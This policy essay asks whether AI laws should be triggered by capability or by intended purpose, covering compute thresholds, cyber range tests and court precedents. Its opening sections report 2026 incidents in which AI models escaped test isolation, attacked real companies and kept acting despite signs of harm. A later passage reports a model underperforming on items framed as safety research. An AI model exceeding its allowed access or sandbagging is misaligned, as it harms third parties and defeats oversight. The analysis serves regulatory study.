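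In July 2026, OpenAI's models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* states that the models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to an independent review by the research institute METR, described in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* identifies the model mainly responsible as an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release.

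Anthropic then searched the records of about 141,000 of its test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. Neither Anthropic nor the outside firm that built the tests knew about it. In one case, a model gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, a model published malicious software, which 15 real systems ran. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026.

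Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the model had treated those systems as within the test's scope. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges a separate case in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it access.

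The intended-purpose test covers little of this. The developers wanted to measure the models' abilities and did not want them to attack real companies.

### What Anthropic concluded

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because the models appeared to mistake the real systems for part of the exercise. In September, it partly withdrew that explanation in a fuller assessment. Anthropic now thinks it relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

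The assessment found that the models disregarded or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning, and that they were willing to risk harm to complete a task, which it calls recklessness. Anthropic was most worried about Mythos 5, which had published the malicious software. Anthropic's researchers reran parts of that incident with clearer signs that the environment was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

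Anthropic found no sign that the models had tried to hide what they did or had pursued goals beyond the task. Its audits before release had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. In a simulated version of one such test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about applying these figures to real situations.

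Anthropic is judging its own products here, and METR had not yet finished its independent investigation. But several of the findings are unfavourable to the company, and it published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check its analysis. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as planned.

### The European Commission's inquiries

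The Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models. The Commission could not investigate breaches or impose fines until 2 August 2026, a year after the rules began to apply (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The office had 145 staff at the time, 34 of them in its regulation and compliance team.

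Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Among other things, the office asks developers of the most advanced models whether the models run in environments they cannot escape.

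On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to a spokesperson, the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

The main legal obstacle is the research exemption. Some lawyers argue that it exempts testing from the Act, and Article 2(8) does mention testing before a model goes on the market. OpenAI can add that it never planned to market its prototype. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission can point to Article 55, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess systemic risks from a model's development as well as its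 use.

Article 2(8) also does not exempt testing "in real world conditions", and the models did reach the real internet. But the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a simulated environment, to gather data, and OpenAI and Anthropic had meant to run simulations. Their intentions could therefore determine whether the exemption protects them, even though the harm occurred because events did not follow those intentions.

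The Commission probably has a stronger case over released models than over prototypes, but no court has decided the question.

The duty to report has a similar gap. The EU AI Act requires serious incidents to be reported to the AI Office "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*), and OpenAI did notify the office. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. If the incident had involved only an unreleased prototype, the office might have had to rely on OpenAI's goodwill.

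### Would a capability trigger have done better?

The EU already has a capability trigger for general-purpose models, based on the computing power used in training. Developers of the most advanced models must address risks that include cyberattacks and loss of control (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). These duties existed before the incidents, but it is unclear whether they apply to unreleased models, because they depend on a model being placed on the market as well as on its capability.

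A trigger based on capability alone could apply as soon as a model passed a threshold in training. It would have covered OpenAI's prototype and made the argument about release unnecessary. Whether it would have prevented any harm depends on the duty that came with it:

| Duty | When it would apply | Likely effect on the 2026 incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model's ability to attack computers | Before release | None, because the developers were already doing this |
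| Have an independent expert check that the test environment is isolated | Before a test without the usual safeguards | Would probably have prevented Anthropic's incidents, but might have missed the unknown flaw that OpenAI's models exploited |
| Stop the test if a model reaches the internet | During the test | Could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face |
| Report serious incidents | Afterwards | Too late for the first victims, but could warn other developers |

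Many proposals for capability triggers centre on a duty to test, but in these cases the tests themselves caused the harm. More testing under the same conditions would have created more opportunities for harm.

The duty to stop looks the most promising in OpenAI's case. An internal team saw models reach the internet from their test environment in late May, and the evaluation continued after an alert in June, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. A legal duty would not have guaranteed that anyone acted on the alert, but it would have made it harder to continue the evaluation.

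A reporting duty alone would not have helped Anthropic, because nobody there had noticed the connection. The company started looking only after OpenAI disclosed its own incident, and the first two affected organisations it managed to reach had not detected anything. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January case. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident and New York gives them 72 hours, but neither deadline is much use if nobody knows about the incident. A reporting duty therefore needs to be paired with a duty to monitor tests as they run.

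Legislators could also have covered these tests without measuring the models, because the developers knew that they were telling models to attack computers and had removed the usual safeguards. A containment duty triggered by that activity would have applied to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whether or not they planned to release the model. This trigger corresponds to one of Kwon and Casper's criteria, that a system runs with reduced safeguards.

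On its own, such a rule would also cover a student who tests a small, weak model on a practice network. Anthropic has run cybersecurity tests since February 2025, and an open connection would probably have mattered less with the models of that time. A rule could therefore require containment based on the activity and set how strict the containment must be based on the model's capability. The British institute's test would need different rules, because its staff connected the model to the internet on purpose. They would have needed limits on what the model could do online and somebody able to stop it.

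## Can a law define and measure what an AI system can do?

A rule that requires stricter containment for more capable models needs a way to measure how capable a model is. The German court could tell what the shop headsets did from how they worked, and an exporter can calculate a chip's performance from its technical data. No specification lists everything a large AI model can do, so its developer has to find out by testing. Legislators have mostly avoided this problem by counting the arithmetic operations used to train a model. That number is fairly easy to establish but only loosely related to what the model can do.

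### The EU's rule for the most capable models

A capability trigger in the AI Act has been in force since August 2025. Article 3 defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. Article 51 classifies a model with such capabilities as having "systemic risk". Its developer must evaluate it, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft and tampering.

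The definition of high-impact capabilities compares models with one another and does not name anything a model must be able to do. Suppose a model can give a novice real help with a biological weapon, and two years later the leading models are all far more capable. The old model is as dangerous as before, but on a literal reading it no longer has high-impact capabilities, because it no longer matches the most advanced models.

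Article 51 refers to "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", including benchmarks, for deciding whether a model meets the definition. It does not name a test or set a score. Instead, it relies on a presumption that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations meet the definition. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model reaches that threshold or the developer learns that it will.

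The words "or learning that it will" reflect the main advantage of counting operations, which is that it can be done before there is a model to test. A developer books its chips and plans its training run months in advance, so it knows roughly how many operations the run will take.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists what it has to consider:

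- the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the computing power used
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- benchmark results, including how autonomously the model works and which tools it can use
- its reach, with a presumption of high impact at 10,000 registered business users in the EU, and its number of end users

The last item does not measure ability. Gaining customers does not make a model better at writing malicious code, although a fault in the model could then harm more people.

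### Calculating the training compute

Developers can estimate the operations for training a typical language model with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model processes. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more, for a total of six.

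| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | No |
| 70 billion | 25 trillion | 1.05 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

The first two models are the same size, but the second trained for longer. It crosses the threshold after about 23.8 trillion tokens, but there is no reason to expect a dangerous ability to appear at that point.

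The formula overstates training compute if it counts every parameter in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion at a time, training it on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. Counting all the parameters would give 1.2 × 10²⁶. A regulator who knew only the model's advertised size could therefore overestimate the compute by a factor of twenty.

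### The American triggers

California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws on the most powerful models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The California and New York laws use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, as did the repealed export rule on model weights. The first version of the main federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), uses the same threshold. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the bill in July.

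| Law or bill | Training operations | Role of the developer's size |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵, or designation by the Commission | None |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10²⁶ | Main duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | More than 10²⁶ | Heavier duties in two steps, based on revenue and AI spending |

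Revenue does not measure capability either. It shows whether a developer can afford compliance staff, and a revenue threshold can exclude a company that has raised billions from investors but has nothing to sell yet. An earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, used such a threshold even to define a "frontier developer", as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes. The FRONTIER Act corrected this by defining a frontier developer as anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model above the compute threshold. A "large" frontier developer has also earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development within three years. A "very large" one, which a licensed outside organisation would have to assess, meets higher thresholds of $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

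These laws describe the danger by the harm a model could cause, but they determine which models are covered by the amount of computation used in training. Brookings explains that SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could lead to more than fifty deaths or more than a billion dollars in damage. The FRONTIER Act uses similar figures. Neither covers a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, even if somebody shows that it could cause such a disaster, whereas the European Commission could designate that model for oversight.

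The FRONTIER Act improves on the AI Act's treatment of unreleased models. Its definition of a foundation model covers models "used" in commerce as well as those made available to others, and it would require large developers to decide from their risk assessments whether to use a model internally.

Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and two further bills appeared in late 2026. Under all three, a new regulator would set up evaluations of advanced AI and could block dangerous models, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. The MONITOR Act goes furthest by requiring approval before release. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act as including emergency powers against models that pose a serious and immediate danger.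 An official could use a compute threshold to decide which models to examine, but would need evidence about what a particular model does to show that it is dangerous enough to block.

### What a count of training operations misses

Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computation. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take less than 10²⁵ in three and a half years. A fixed computation threshold would then miss more and more models that can do the same harm.

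Under the FRONTIER Act, officials are to consider "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency" when they review the law's threshold, but they can only raise it. Raising it makes sense if the current threshold will soon cover ordinary, harmless models, but does not help if smaller training runs become enough to produce dangerous ones. California's legislators left even less room for adjustment by dropping a provision that would have let the attorney general change by regulation which developers the law covers.

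Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger model's output, causes a similar problem. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of such output takes 1.2 × 10²³ operations, about 1% of the European threshold. Recital 111 of the AI Act also counts the computation used to generate synthetic training data. If the larger model uses a trillion parameters per token, generating those 2 trillion tokens takes about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the total is still less than half the threshold. The recital does not mention the operations used to train the larger model, the source of most of the small model's ability. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 addressed this by covering expensive models distilled from a frontier model.

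Fine-tuning adds little to the count of operations used to train a model. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on another billion tokens takes about 4 × 10²⁰ operations, but if those tokens are well chosen, the model may become much better at a specialised task or stop refusing dangerous requests.

Like California's law, the FRONTIER Act counts the operations used in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) as well as those in the original training run. The wording leaves unclear whether a start-up has trained a frontier model if it spends a few hundred dollars fine-tuning a published model that took 10²⁶ operations to train. If the original run counts towards the start-up's total, it has, and thousands of hobbyists could become frontier developers. If only the start-up's own fine-tuning counts, almost nobody who modifies someone else's model will ever be covered.

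The opposite error also occurs but is less worrying. A developer with poor data and an inefficient method can use more than 10²⁵ operations and still produce a mediocre model.

### Computation after training

Developers and users can also improve a model's results by spending more computation when they run it. The model can reason for longer, or try the same problem many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is:

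1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With a 5% chance per attempt, fifty attempts give a 92% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts are especially useful for hacking, because an attacker can usually tell at once which one worked.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds nothing in the AI Act, the revoked American executive order of 2023 or Britain's emerging code of practice that imposes obligations based on the computation a model uses when answering. As an illustration, it suggests that an ability needing 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ if the model can compensate by reasoning longer or making repeated attempts. A model's abilities also depend on its scaffolding (the software around it), which someone other than the developer often builds. But CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that California's and New York's laws impose duties only on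 developers.

Ansari sorts twenty ways of governing AI at this stage into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rates how ready each one is. For example, a cloud company could check who its customers are, as banks do, or someone could verify which model a service is running. Fifteen of the twenty have some commercial technology behind them today, but that rating means only that a major provider uses the underlying technology, not that a regulator could rely on it. The ratings are also one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven, agreed on five and was slightly more pessimistic about the other two.

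Ansari finds that the methods do worse against people who want to evade the rules. None of the twenty methods is adequate against a state that runs its own powerful models, and anyone who can fine-tune a model can remove the safeguards built into it. Controls outside the model, such as a cloud company's right to close an account, can still work after fine-tuning, but not if the user owns the hardware.

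Monitoring how people use a model also intrudes on their privacy far more than monitoring how a company trains one. A large training run involves one customer renting thousands of chips for months, while the finished model may answer millions of questions a day, some about illnesses or legal trouble. Ansari seems right to conclude that training thresholds are still useful for a first selection of models but cannot be the whole system.

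### How to build a test for a dangerous ability

The alternative to counting operations is to see what the model does. For cyberattacks, testers usually build a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network that the model tries to break into.

Lawmakers first have to decide which ability matters. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model reaches the "Critical" threshold for hacking if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal. Words like "many", "hardened" and "new" leave room for argument, but they describe the danger much more directly than a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations does.

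The testers then build a network that represents the danger and decide which tools to give the model, how long to let it work, how to word its instructions, how many attempts to allow and whether to leave its safeguards on. Each choice can change the result. A model that can only write text cannot break into anything until someone connects it to a command line. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts will probably look harmless if the testers try once and dangerous if they try fifty times.

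Different versions of a model can also score differently. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to compromise. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that an early version finished in three of ten attempts and a later one in six. With so few attempts, chance may have produced part of the gap. But only the later version would have crossed a legal threshold set at a 50% success rate.

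The choice of tasks also affects how large the gap between two models appears. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI on 226 challenges based on real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of them (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, though most of the challenges remained unsolved. On the British institute's hardest network, the same two models scored at opposite ends of the scale.

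### The cyber tests of December 2026

That network is called Zero Energy. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that The Last Ones simulated a small, weakly defended company and that the institute then built harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a flaw that would let a model in. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) adds that the network's security design had been reviewed.

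The testers switched off the models' safeguards against hacking and gave them no human help.

| Model | Result on Zero Energy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs |

An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

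The test was easier than a real attack because no security staff were watching the network and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than the testers had intended. The error shows that a capability test can go wrong. The extra access could explain some of the models' speed, but GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so the network was not trivially easy to compromise. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

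The institute thinks the result supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models. A model needs to meet only one of the two parts of OpenAI's definition to get that rating. The result fits the second part well, because the models carried out a complete attack on a hardened network and found routes nobody had planned. It is weaker evidence for the first part, which concerns many real critical systems, because the test used one simulated company.

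The released version of Astra has safeguards, so the result does not show what a member of the public can do with it. In OpenAI's own tests of ways to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A legislator therefore has to specify whether the law means the model with safeguards or without them. A duty to protect the weights is better based on tests without safeguards, since a thief could remove them. For a decision on public release, the safeguards matter as well, and testers should try to defeat them.

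### Why a failed test proves little

A model that breaks into a network during a test is clearly able to do so under those conditions. A failure is much harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may have chosen the wrong tools, worded the task badly or stopped too early.

Chance adds to the uncertainty. If a model fails twelve independent attempts in a row, its true success rate could be as high as 22% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who made fifty attempts would almost certainly succeed. By the same calculation, GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes are compatible with a true rate as low as 78%. For most safety decisions, though, it makes little difference whether a model breaks in four times out of five or every time.

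A model may also perform below its ability. In November 2026, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of graded coding items presented as safety research and about 16% of matched items presented as capabilities research.

An AI model's test result can become wrong without any change to the model's weights, because somebody may later find a better prompt or build better scaffolding. A headset doesn't have this problem. If a manager puts one on and hears nothing from the fitting rooms, a technician can tell whether it needs a repair or just the press of a button, and nobody will discover a year later that it had an ability the technician missed.

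### Rules that allow for errors in measurement

Legislators can still use uncertain measurements if the law provides a way to correct mistakes. The AI Act does this by making the compute threshold a presumption. Under Article 52, a developer above the threshold can argue that its model exceptionally does not pose systemic risks, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. If the Commission has designated a model, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months.

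Putting the burden on the developer is sensible because it knows the model best and can run the most tests. But to rebut the presumption, the developer has to show that its model cannot do something, and the model's failure to do it in tests is poor evidence of that. The developer would have a stronger case if it could also explain the failure, for example by showing that it trained the model almost entirely on protein structures and that the model barely handles computer code.

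Letting developers rebut a presumption that they are covered corrects only over-inclusion, since no developer below the threshold will volunteer to be covered. An early version of California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, tried to correct under-inclusion as well. It also covered models trained with less computation if they could be expected to perform as well as a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. Developers could claim an exemption if they determined that their model could not cause massive harm. Comparing models with 2024 performance would have kept the standard fixed as algorithms improved, but someone would have had to judge what counted as equal performance.

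Repeated testing can catch abilities that emerge after release. The FRONTIER Act would require a new assessment when a developer significantly changes how it deploys a model, for instance by publishing the weights or adding a feature that raises the risk. Better scaffolding built by users would not trigger a new assessment, so regulators would also need tests at regular intervals.

The tests themselves have to change. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. By December, two models were completing Zero Energy, a much harder network, every time, so it can no longer show which is the better hacker. A law that named a particular test would be out of date within months, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on it. The FRONTIER Act leaves the methods to licensed outside organisations, which would have to explain how they will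 keep up with the technology. The government would have to revoke an organisation's licence if its methods became obsolete.

With a safety margin, the duty starts before anyone has proved the dangerous ability, which deals with the remaining doubt. OpenAI took this approach with Astra before release. Its preliminary tests had not shown that the model met the "Critical" definition, but the results were strong enough that the company said it "cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time". It therefore prepared stronger safeguards, months before the British results supported the rating.

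The width of the margin should depend on how much a model can improve between tests. GPT-5.6 Sol never completed Zero Energy and GPT-6 Astra completed it in every finished run, so a regulator who looked only at complete break-ins would have had no warning. Counting the attack steps a model completes would give earlier notice. A wider margin covers more harmless models, but further tests can release their developers from the duty, while a developer who publishes a dangerous model's weights cannot recall them.

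## Which trigger suits which duty?

A safety margin brings some harmless models under a duty, which matters more when the duty is more burdensome. Most developers can manage a few hours of paperwork, but a ban on release could ruin a company. The choice between capability and intended purpose also depends on the duty, because a test that works well for a duty to inform employees could be unfair as grounds for imprisonment.

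### The argument for capability triggers

Supporters of capability triggers make four main claims:

1. Intention is hard to prove.
2. Intention can change overnight.
3. The party that would bear the duty also declares the intention.
4. A capability exists before anyone has suffered harm.

Outsiders cannot see intentions, but authorities often infer them from outward facts, as American device regulators do. Abilities can also be hard to prove, since a large AI model may have an ability even if it fails a test for it. The difficulty of proving intent is therefore a reason to prefer a capability trigger mainly for devices such as the shop headsets, whose functions follow from their construction.

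When a system's intended use changes, a law can impose the duty then, as Article 25 of the AI Act does. That is good enough if little has happened in the meantime, but too late if an employer has already collected two years of records or thousands of people have downloaded a model's weights. Capabilities also change, such as when a vendor updates its software, so a capability trigger needs repeated checks too.

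Self-declaration is a problem for both triggers, because vendors state the intended use of their own systems and developers run many of the capability tests on their own models. But other people can repeat a capability test. If a company reports that its model cannot break into a network, a government institute can run the test itself. No test can establish whether a vendor's stated use is sincere, and even if it is, customers may use the system for something else.

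The claim about timing is a good argument against waiting for actual use, but a weaker one against intended purpose, since a company normally decides what a product is for before selling it. Capability is the better trigger when the danger has nothing to do with that purpose. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) describes such a case involving MegaSyn, an AI program for discovering medicines. A regulator who looked only at that purpose would have had no reason to worry. In 2021, two researchers swapped a 1 and a 0 to reverse the setting that made the program avoid toxic molecules. Within hours, running on a 2015 MacBook, it had listed more than 40,000 toxins, some predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX.

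However, someone would still have needed chemicals and equipment to make the toxins before they could hurt anyone. Even if all four claims are true, they show only that capability is a useful early sign of danger, not how much a developer or an employer should have to do about it.

### The argument for intended purpose

The opposing argument is that people never misuse most capable systems, and that broad duties deter useful work.

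The claim about misuse is plausible for office software, although misuse inside a company is hard to quantify because it rarely comes to light. Even rare misuse can justify a duty if it does enough damage. The claim also has little force where the harm does not depend on misuse. German labour courts, for example, take the view that employees are under pressure as soon as their employer is able to monitor them.

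Some evidence suggests that duties deter useful work. The 2013 export control on intrusion software worried security researchers who wanted to report flaws. In *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*, Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) draw on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society groups to report that some companies limit or avoid high-risk AI even when they lose business as a result, and that customers hesitate to adopt AI for fear of legal consequences. Maria Zerhusen of the German company Empion objected that nobody would regulate a computer because somebody could write a ransom note on it.

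However, these companies were discussing the AI Act, whose high-risk category already depends mainly on intended purpose, and they still faced that uncertainty. Many complained about unclear categories and heavy documentation, which can deter people under either trigger. The companies also have an interest in lighter rules, and we cannot tell from 15 interviews how much useful AI the Act has prevented.

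Zerhusen's comparison is a convincing argument against heavy duties for every capable system. It is less convincing against light duties, or against duties for systems that can do far more damage than a ransom note.

### Weighing misuse against use

Anderljung and Hazell offer a way to compare these effects, which they call the misuse-use tradeoff. They developed it for restrictions such as content filters and limits on access, but it can also help with oversight duties. It multiplies two ratios:

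tradeoff = value ratio × targetedness ratio

The value ratio compares the total harm from misuse with the total benefit from legitimate use:

value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

The targetedness ratio measures how well a rule separates the two:

targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses caught by mistake) × (average effect on those misuses ÷ average effect on those uses)

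One sentence in the paper defines targetedness as the inverse ratio, but the rest of the argument fits the equation. If the result is above 1, the harm the rule prevents outweighs the useful activity it destroys.

For example, suppose 1,020 firms use the same meeting software. Twenty secretly use it to rate their staff, and each causes €50,000 of harm. The other 1,000 use it legitimately and each gain €1,000. Total harm and total benefit are both €1 million, so the value ratio is 1.

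We can compare three rules. The first imposes a light duty, such as keeping a log that staff can inspect, which halves the harm in the firms it covers but also reduces legitimate users' benefit by 5%. The second is a ban, which removes both the harm and the benefit. The third imposes the light duty only on firms that declare they use the software to rate people. We assume this covers ten firms that rate their staff openly and fairly, and two of the twenty secretive firms, because those two admit to part of what they do.

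| Rule | Harm prevented | Benefit lost | Tradeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light duty for every firm with the software | €500,000 | €50,000 | 10 |
| Ban for every firm with the software | €1,000,000 | €1,000,000 | 1 |
| Light duty for firms that declare the purpose | €50,000 | €500 | 100 |

These invented figures illustrate two points. A capability trigger can be worthwhile with a light duty and pointless with a heavy one. A purpose trigger can have by far the best ratio and still leave 95% of the harm in place, so legislators should look at the totals as well.

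Anderljung and Hazell expect capability restrictions to be blunt because such restrictions apply long before anyone knows what a particular user will do. A request for the best way to hack a network could come from a criminal or from somebody hired to protect it. They consider these restrictions justified when the potential harm is large, later measures would not work well enough, and a targeted way to intervene exists. Chemical weapons meet the first two conditions, since the damage is hard to limit once somebody has released a toxin.

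They also favour measures that barely affect legitimate users, such as marking AI-generated images so that platforms can recognise them. Many oversight duties have this advantage. For example, a company that logs the use of its software can still use it normally, and an investigator can later check the log to find out who misused it.

The framework defines misuse as intentional use for harmful ends, so it leaves out accidents. The attacks that AI models carried out on real companies during tests in 2026 would not count as misuse, because the models' developers did not intend them.

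### Why courts ask for more before they punish

The German labour courts' test has mild consequences, since an employer who buys a spreadsheet program has to negotiate with the works council but isn't punished. Courts usually want to know more about a person's intentions or knowledge when the consequence is prison or a large award of damages.

In *2 BvR 2233/07* (2009), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG) considered section 202c of the Criminal Code, which punishes people who prepare to spy on or intercept data by making, obtaining or passing on a computer program whose purpose is to commit such a crime. When the court ruled, the maximum penalty was a year in prison.

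A computer science lecturer in Berlin feared prosecution for giving students security tools such as nmap, which gathers information about other computers. Hackers often use nmap before an attack, and the lecturer assumed that a few students had misused the tools. Both the lecturer and a Linux user who had installed nmap complained to the court.

The judges held that the developer must have made or modified the program with the intention of committing these crimes. That intention must be visible from outside, for example in the program itself or in marketing clearly aimed at illegal use. It is not enough for the program to be suitable for crime, or even especially suitable.

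A third complainant managed a company that tests clients' security by trying to break in. The company used ordinary tools like nmap but also obtained malicious software from dubious internet forums. The court accepted that criminals had probably written this software to commit crimes. But the manager was not preparing a crime, because the clients had agreed to the tests. A conviction therefore depends on both what the developer wanted and what the person who has the program expects to happen.

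All three complaints formally failed, but the complainants got the interpretation of the law they had wanted. The court did not admit the complaints for decision because the law did not cover what the complainants were doing.

German courts have therefore treated a spreadsheet as "intended" to monitor employees because it can, but have not treated a hacking tool's "purpose" as criminal merely because it can break into computers. This is partly because one rule carries criminal penalties and the other imposes a duty to negotiate. The German constitution forbids courts to stretch a criminal law beyond its wording, so the constitutional judges could not have read "purpose" as suitability. Labour judges were free to interpret the duty to negotiate more broadly.

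The history of section 202c supports the same conclusion. In *Stellungnahme*, an expert opinion for the Bundestag, Stuckenberg warned that people can commit these crimes with harmless everyday programs, so a program's suitability for crime must not be enough. Parliament's legal committee agreed. The Criminal Code does use suitability in a rule on tools for forging money, but lawyers generally read that rule as covering only tools that are useful only for forgery, which excludes a high-quality colour copier.

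### American cases on drugs and copyright

American judges have taken a middle course with drug paraphernalia. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Posters 'N' Things, Ltd. v. United States* (1994), an Iowa shop owner had sold pipes, scales and "Coke Kits". Federal law banned the sale of items "primarily intended or designed for use" with illegal drugs, and the owner argued that "intended" referred to the seller's intention.

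The court disagreed and decided that the phrase refers to how customers in general are likely to use the item. It reasoned that a seller wants to make a sale and does not care what happens next. If the government had to prove that the seller wanted customers to take drugs, people who sold cocaine kits could escape by showing they had no such aim. The German labour courts have a similar concern about employers.

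But "likely to" is a narrower test than "able to". Anyone can use a razor blade to prepare cocaine, but most razor blades are never used that way. The court explained that such items may count as drug paraphernalia because of the instructions that come with them or the way a shop displays them. The government must also prove that the seller knew about the likely drug use, but it need not prove what any particular customer planned.

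In copyright law, a product's capability for lawful use can protect its seller from liability. The Congressional Research Service traces this defence to the Supreme Court's 1984 *Sony* decision on video recorders. People could use a recorder to infringe copyright, but it also had substantial lawful uses, so Sony was not liable merely for selling it.

File-sharing companies later relied on the same defence, but it failed in the U.S. Supreme Court case *MGM Studios, Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd* (2005). The Court held that a company is liable if it distributes a product with the aim of promoting infringement, as shown by clear statements or other active steps. It added that merely knowing about infringement is not enough, and neither is providing ordinary services such as technical support.

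The court confirmed this approach in March 2026, when it overturned a billion-dollar verdict against the internet provider Cox. According to Jones Day's *ISPs Off the Hook*, Cox would have been liable only if it had encouraged infringement or offered a service tailored to it, meaning one without substantial lawful uses. All nine justices agreed on the result, but two did not join the main opinion (SCOTUSblog, *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*).

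| Possible consequence | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| A German employer must negotiate with the works council | The software is able to monitor employees |
| An American shop owner goes to prison | Customers are likely to use the goods with illegal drugs, and the owner knows it |
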